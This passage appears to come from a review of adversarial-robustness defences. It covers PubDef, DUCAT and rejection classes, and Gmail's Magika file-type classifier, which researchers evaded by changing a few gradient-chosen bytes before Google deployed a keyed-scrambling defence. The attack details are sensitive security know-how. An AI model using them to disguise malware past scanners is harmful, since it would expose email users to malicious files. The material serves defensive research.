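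Keeping the true label is harder than rejecting, because the classifier must choose the twin of the right label, not just detect that the image was altered. Twins also give the operator a less useful warning. Wang and colleagues treat an answer from a twin as a sign of a possible attack, but the twins are also trained on clean images, so some clean images will probably cause false alarms.

A defender could turn DUCAT into a rejection method by returning null whenever a twin has the highest score. Some of DAWA's successes may be images classified as the twin of a wrong label, and this version would reject them. It would also reject every image that DUCAT now labels correctly through a twin. Yu and colleagues do not report how many examples fall into each group.

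### Training on attacks from public models

PubDef, a defence by Sitawarin and colleagues, needs no extra outputs. It assumes an attacker who downloads public models and runs known attacks on them, but can't train a model or send the target many queries. The researchers expect query limits and monitoring to deal with other attackers. They think the assumption suits malware detection and authentication, where one failed attempt may expose the attacker.

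The defender trains on adversarial examples from a few public models, which PubDef selects as follows:

1. Sort the public models by how their makers trained them: normally, against L-infinity attacks, against L2 attacks, or against image corruption such as blur.
2. Pick one model from each group, taking the most robust where robustness applies.
3. Attack the resulting classifier from every public model. If another model in a group does more damage than the chosen one, swap them.

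The defender then builds PGD examples on the chosen models and trains the classifier on them with their true labels, alongside clean images. These examples don't depend on the classifier being trained, so the defender can prepare them once. The researchers estimate that 50 epochs of PubDef take about as long as 26 epochs of adversarial training.

The table gives accuracy on clean images and under the most damaging of the transfer attacks, which used 24 public models and 11 methods. The adversarially trained models are the best on RobustBench with the same network design.

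| Classifier | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on ImageNet, but by 5.3 on CIFAR-100. The dustbin class lowered it by 3.88 points on CIFAR-10 and rejected 8.74% of clean photographs. If the attacker is limited to public models, a null class that rejects so many clean inputs would be hard to justify, because PubDef already labels 88.6% of attacked photographs correctly.

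Training covered only four of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and three on each of the other datasets. Still, accuracy under the worst unseen attack was only 1.7 points lower than under the seen ones on CIFAR-10, 1.8 lower on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 lower on ImageNet. By comparison, the outlier class generalised far less well from FGSM to JSMA. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred examples have more in common than researchers had assumed. Training on all 24 public models raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about one.

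But attackers can now use more surrogates. Sitawarin and colleagues found that attacking four public models at once did no better than attacking the best single model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, instead chose four models at random from a pool of twenty at each step of the attack. With a standard momentum attack on ImageNet photographs and changes of up to 16/255, the average success rate against eight targets rose from 72.6% with four fixed models to 88.4%, with the same amount of computation. Using all twenty models at every step raised it to 93.2% but took five times as much computation. Four of the targets had defences, but none used PubDef.

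The attacker might also train their own surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* found that defended surrogates usually work better against defended targets. The PubDef tests included defended surrogates, since half of the 24 public models had some kind of robust training. But none was a copy of PubDef, and anyone with suitable training data could make one by following the published method.

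PubDef also needs an added defence against query-based attacks. Under an attack with 1,000 queries per image, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for adversarial training. Adding random noise to each input raised PubDef's accuracy under attack to 79.8%, slightly above the 78.9% of an adversarially trained model with the same noise. But the noise also cut PubDef's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%, which removed most of its advantage on clean images.

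### Gmail's file-type classifier

*Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the scanner for Gmail attachments processes hundreds of billions of files a week. Specialised malware scanners are too slow to run on all of them, so a small neural network, also called Magika, helps identify each file's type, such as PDF or Windows program, and Gmail can then send the file to the right scanner. An attacker who disguises a malicious file's type may get it past a scanner that was never designed to examine it.

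Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gmail's permission in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Gmail was running Magika with the same parameters Google had published, so outsiders had white-box access to a production system. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers used its gradients to find the most influential bytes, then tried replacements for them.

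When the altered files didn't need to open, changing 5 bytes was enough to disguise 90% of them. When they changed only bytes that a program ignores, such as comments, they needed 13 bytes to reach 90% across seven common formats. They also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, but they had to remove the file's extension because Gmail appears to send anything ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output.

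The obvious remedy was to run a private version of the model that differs from the public one. Nasr and colleagues tried several such versions, assuming that the attacker knows the method and can train surrogate models on similar data.

| Private version | What it achieved | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained from a new random start | With 10 bytes changed, attack success fell from 90% to 35% | Attacking several surrogates at once restored most of it |
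| Different network design | The attacker had to change more bytes | Surrogates of varied designs transferred better |
| Reads secret positions in the file | Examples from one surrogate transferred poorly | With up to 4,096 surrogates, success passed 90% |
| Adversarial training | Resisted changes up to the size used in training | Larger changes succeeded, and clean accuracy fell from 99% to 97% or lower |
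| Gradients trained to differ from the public model's | Examples from the public model transferred less well | The attacker trained more surrogates in the same way |

Adversarial training with changes of up to 10 bytes lowered clean accuracy by two points. With 15 bytes, clean accuracy fell below 90%, which would affect a very large number of files at Gmail's scale.

The version that worked cuts the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16, scrambles each block with a secret key, and trains the network on the result. The scrambling is a single round of AES, a standard cipher that normally uses at least ten. Accuracy dropped sharply with more rounds, because they hide the patterns from the network as well as from the attacker. With one round, the classifier was still useful, and the scrambling added less than a microsecond per file.

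To test the defence, Nasr and colleagues trained 512 surrogates, each with its own key, and searched for changes that fooled all of them. This attack needed 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Mahmood and colleagues had left a similar test of their secretly transformed networks to future work. Google has deployed the defence tested by Nasr and colleagues in Gmail.

The attack success rate fell from 90% with 13 bytes changed to 20% with 50, which is a large improvement, but part of it comes from hiding the parameters. A fairer baseline is the retrained model, against which 35% of attacks succeeded with 10 bytes and a single surrogate. Some of the remaining successes may also be ordinary errors, since changing many bytes at random can mislead the classifier too. Changing 50 bytes is also not very difficult, because many common formats typically let an attacker change at least 2,000 of a file's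 first 2,048 bytes without harming it, and Magika reads the first 512 of those. An attacker who stole the key or could send enough queries would still succeed.

Magika can also leave a file's type unspecified. Fratantonio and colleagues trained an UNKNOWN output on random bytes, similar to the rubbish classes of the 1990s, which changed accuracy by less than 0.05%. They also set a confidence threshold for each file type. If no type passes its threshold, Magika returns "unknown" or, for text, a general "text" label. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026) describes the same use of thresholds in version 1.0.1.

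### When to reject and when to answer

Whether an "unknown" label protects anyone depends on what the system does next. If unknown files skipped the specialised scanners, attackers would try to get that label, and a null class would make their work easier. If unknown files went to several scanners, attackers would gain nothing by causing the label, but the extra scanning would take considerable computation. Google has put the share of unidentified files at 3%, which is 3 billion out of every 100 billion. Blocking these files would take less computation and would stop the attacker, but it would also block ordinary senders whose files look odd.

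If a wrong label does 1 unit of harm and a rejection does c units, rejecting an input is better than labelling it when the chance of a wrong label is greater than c. Under the strongest attack from a public model, PubDef mislabels 11.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs, so rejecting all the attacked photographs would help only if c were below 0.114. DUCAT's error rate under DAWA is 70.48%, so rejecting all the attacked inputs would help for any c below 0.7048.

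In practice, nobody knows in advance which inputs are adversarial, so false rejections of clean inputs count too. Suppose one input in a thousand is adversarial, every attack would succeed without the null class, and the null class catches them all. With a false rejection rate of 0.5%, the classifier rejects about five clean inputs and one adversarial input for each wrong label it prevents, so c has to be below about 1/6. At the dustbin class's false rejection rate of 8.74%, c has to be below about 1/88.

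Rejection suits a laboratory that can repeat a test cheaply, or a service whose reviewers see few enough cases to examine each one properly, as Hosseini and colleagues had in mind in 2017. It also suits systems where the attacker bears the consequences of rejection, such as a login that refuses them.

Rejection is a poor choice when the attacker wants it, as may be the case with an altered stop sign. An attacker can also flood a review queue to hide a real attack among the rejected inputs. A defence that keeps the true label gives such attackers no null output to aim for, though they can still try for a wrong label. Rejection also achieves little without a fallback. A null output for a speed limit sign helps only if the car has another source for the limit, such as a map.
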